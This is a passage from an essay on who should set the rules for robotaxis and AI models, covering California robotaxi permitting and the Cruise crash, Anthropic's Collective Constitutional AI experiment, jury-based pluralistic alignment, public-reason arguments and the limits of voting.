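American law divides the power differently. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, sets standards for vehicles and can demand recalls, but it doesn't approve new models before they go on sale. Makers certify their own cars instead. The states license drivers and decide whether driverless cars may operate.

In California, robotaxi companies need permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles and, to carry paying passengers, from the Public Utilities Commission, whose members the governor appoints. San Francisco has no veto, but in 2023 its officials complained that robotaxis were getting in the way of fire engines and asked the commission to move slowly. In August that year the commission voted three to one to let Waymo and Cruise charge for rides at all hours.

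In October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about six metres. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks. So the state could correct its decision quickly, but it did so only after she was seriously injured, and the city still had no power to act.

Attempts to change this have failed. A bill to let large California cities regulate robotaxis did not pass the state Assembly in 2024. In late 2025, after a Waymo car killed a well-known neighbourhood cat, the San Francisco supervisor Jackie Fielder called on the state, without success, to let each county's voters decide whether to allow driverless cars.

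San Franciscans also elect state legislators and the governor, so it would be too simple to call the result undemocratic. A robotaxi that had to obey different driving rules in every town would be hard to build and possibly more dangerous. But residents beside a school know things about the street that a commissioner doesn't. A state could keep one set of driving rules and still let cities choose the permitted pickup locations or keep robotaxis away from school gates for half an hour each morning.

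Congress has been slow to settle how the federal government and the states should divide power over automated cars. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have barred states from setting their own performance standards for these cars, but the Senate never passed it. A successor bill debated in early 2026 proposed that makers compile a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that their cars are safe. A national law that replaces state rules should set a real standard. Otherwise it would remove existing protection and put very little in its place.

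### A constitution from the public

No general law sets out how language models should answer, so developers write most of the rules. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried asking the public what the rules should be. They published the full account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, in 2024.

About 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population, used an online platform called Polis, where they could vote on statements about how an AI system should behave and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

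Polis groups people who vote alike, and the researchers favoured statements with support across the groups. In simplified form, the score multiplies each group's level of agreement. Suppose that 80 per cent of participants belong to one group and 20 per cent to another:

| Statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 80% | 0.36 |
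| B | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 |

B ranks above A even though A has more supporters. This protects a minority more than a majority vote or an average would, but it also favours statements that hardly anyone objects to and leaves out many questions on which people disagree.

The researchers rewrote the successful statements as instructions for choosing between answers and trained a model on them. About half of the ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The public's model did about as well on tests of knowledge and mathematics as a model trained on Anthropic's version, and people found the two about equally helpful and harmless. The public's model also showed less bias across nine social categories, such as age and disability.

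The experiment shows that a developer can train a model on rules from the public without making it less useful. It is weaker as an example of democracy, because participants voted on short statements without discussing them, and the company chose the participants, moderated the statements, translated them into instructions and could have ignored the result. Unlike the Moral Machine's players, though, the participants knew they were proposing rules for a machine.

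In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge model answers, compared their views with its written rules, and changed some of the rules. OpenAI still decided which changes to accept.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) takes a more automatic approach. It fits a small preference model to each person's comparisons, then has a "jury" of these models vote on a language model's possible answers. The preference models differ only in how they weight a shared set of building blocks, so adding a person takes few comparisons and no retraining of the whole system. When values change, a developer can recruit new people and add their models to the jury.

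Freedman tested this on simulated people with sixteenth-, twentieth- and twenty-first-century values, and found that the choice of jurors and voting rule could change the outcome substantially. Anyone can inspect the votes, which is an improvement on a single model that blends everyone's preferences. But unlike members of a real jury, these jurors can't hear evidence or change each other's minds, so they can only apply the preferences they started with.

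### Reasons that everyone could accept

Some philosophers think the debate should move from ethics to politics. In *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), Johannes Himmelreich argues that people will go on disagreeing about how self-driving cars should behave, so a society needs a political solution that people with different moral views can live with. On this view, a correct moral theory wouldn't settle which rules a state may impose on people who disagree.

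Claudia Brändle and Michael Schmidt develop this idea in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason* (2021), using the later work of John Rawls. Reasonable people hold different religions and philosophies, so a law that rests on only one of them gives people who don't share it no good reason to obey. Lawmakers should therefore rely on public reasons, which citizens can accept without adopting someone else's worldview. For example, lawmakers can appeal to the equal protection of life, but not to the belief that suffering purifies the soul, even if most voters hold it.

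This explains what is wrong with a car that favours executives over homeless people. The fact that most people preferred it gives a homeless man no reason to accept that his life should count for less. The same test allows a car to drive more slowly near children, since anyone can see that children are small, quick and bad at judging traffic.

In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling apply a related argument to AI systems in general. An assistant that only does what its user intends may harm other people, and "helpful, honest and harmless" doesn't settle what to do when people's claims conflict. Gabriel and Keeling think developers should instead align a system with principles that come from a fair process, because those are the principles developers could justify to everyone affected. A fair process for a hospital robot may differ from one for a chatbot.

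Under the public-reason view, somebody has to decide which people and reasons count as reasonable, and a government could dismiss its opponents by calling them unreasonable. The view also leaves many questions open. "Save the greater number" and "never trade one life for another" both seem acceptable to citizens of any religion, and the German commission could not choose between them. A vote is a fair way to decide between options that both meet the public-reason standard.

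### Experts, delay and people without a vote

The philosopher John Harris compares surveys about driverless cars to finding out whether the earth is flat by asking what people would prefer. Majorities can be wrong, and most voters know very little about technical matters such as braking distances, so they should listen to engineers on those.

Experts have less of an advantage on values. Paulo and colleagues cite research in which the order and wording of moral dilemmas swayed professional philosophers as well as lay people. An engineer can calculate how many minutes a lower speed would add to a trip and how many injuries it would prevent, but the calculation doesn't show how much delay is acceptable to prevent an injury. It makes sense for experts to supply the estimates and for accountable people to decide the trade-off. In practice the two tasks are hard to separate, because whoever designs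 the reference driver has to do both.

Democratic procedures are also slow. Britain's legal reviewers reported in January 2022, the Act followed in 2024, and the full framework won't be ready until late 2027. Delay can lead to more deaths if automated cars are safer. Britain has about 1,600 road deaths a year. If automated cars did a tenth of the driving and halved the deaths on those miles, each year of waiting would mean about 80 more deaths.

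No company could put that many cars on the road in a year, so delay would probably do far less harm than that. Governments can also let small fleets operate while they finish the rules, as Britain does with pilot schemes. Moving quickly can also cause harm, as the Cruise crash showed. The objection is a stronger argument against waiting for a perfect law than against having a law at all.

The harder problem is that a vote leaves people out. Foreign residents and tourists cross the road too, but usually can't vote in national elections. Countries with no car industry may end up with software whose behaviour other countries' regulators have shaped. The Department for Transport wants its standard to match an international regulation, which it expects to take effect in early 2027 if governments adopt it. Matching it will help companies sell the same car in many places, but will move some decisions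 further from any one country's voters.

People without a vote can still be consulted or protected. Britain's consultation accepted answers from any member of the public, and organisers of a citizens' assembly can invite residents who aren't citizens. Equal protection can also cover non-voters. German law forbids a self-driving car from giving a tourist less protection because she is old, even though she had no part in choosing the government that wrote the law.

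Children and people not yet born can't take part, yet they will live longest with the behavior the robots learn. A legislature can at least schedule a review of its rules, as the German bill did, and today's nine-year-olds will be able to vote within a decade.
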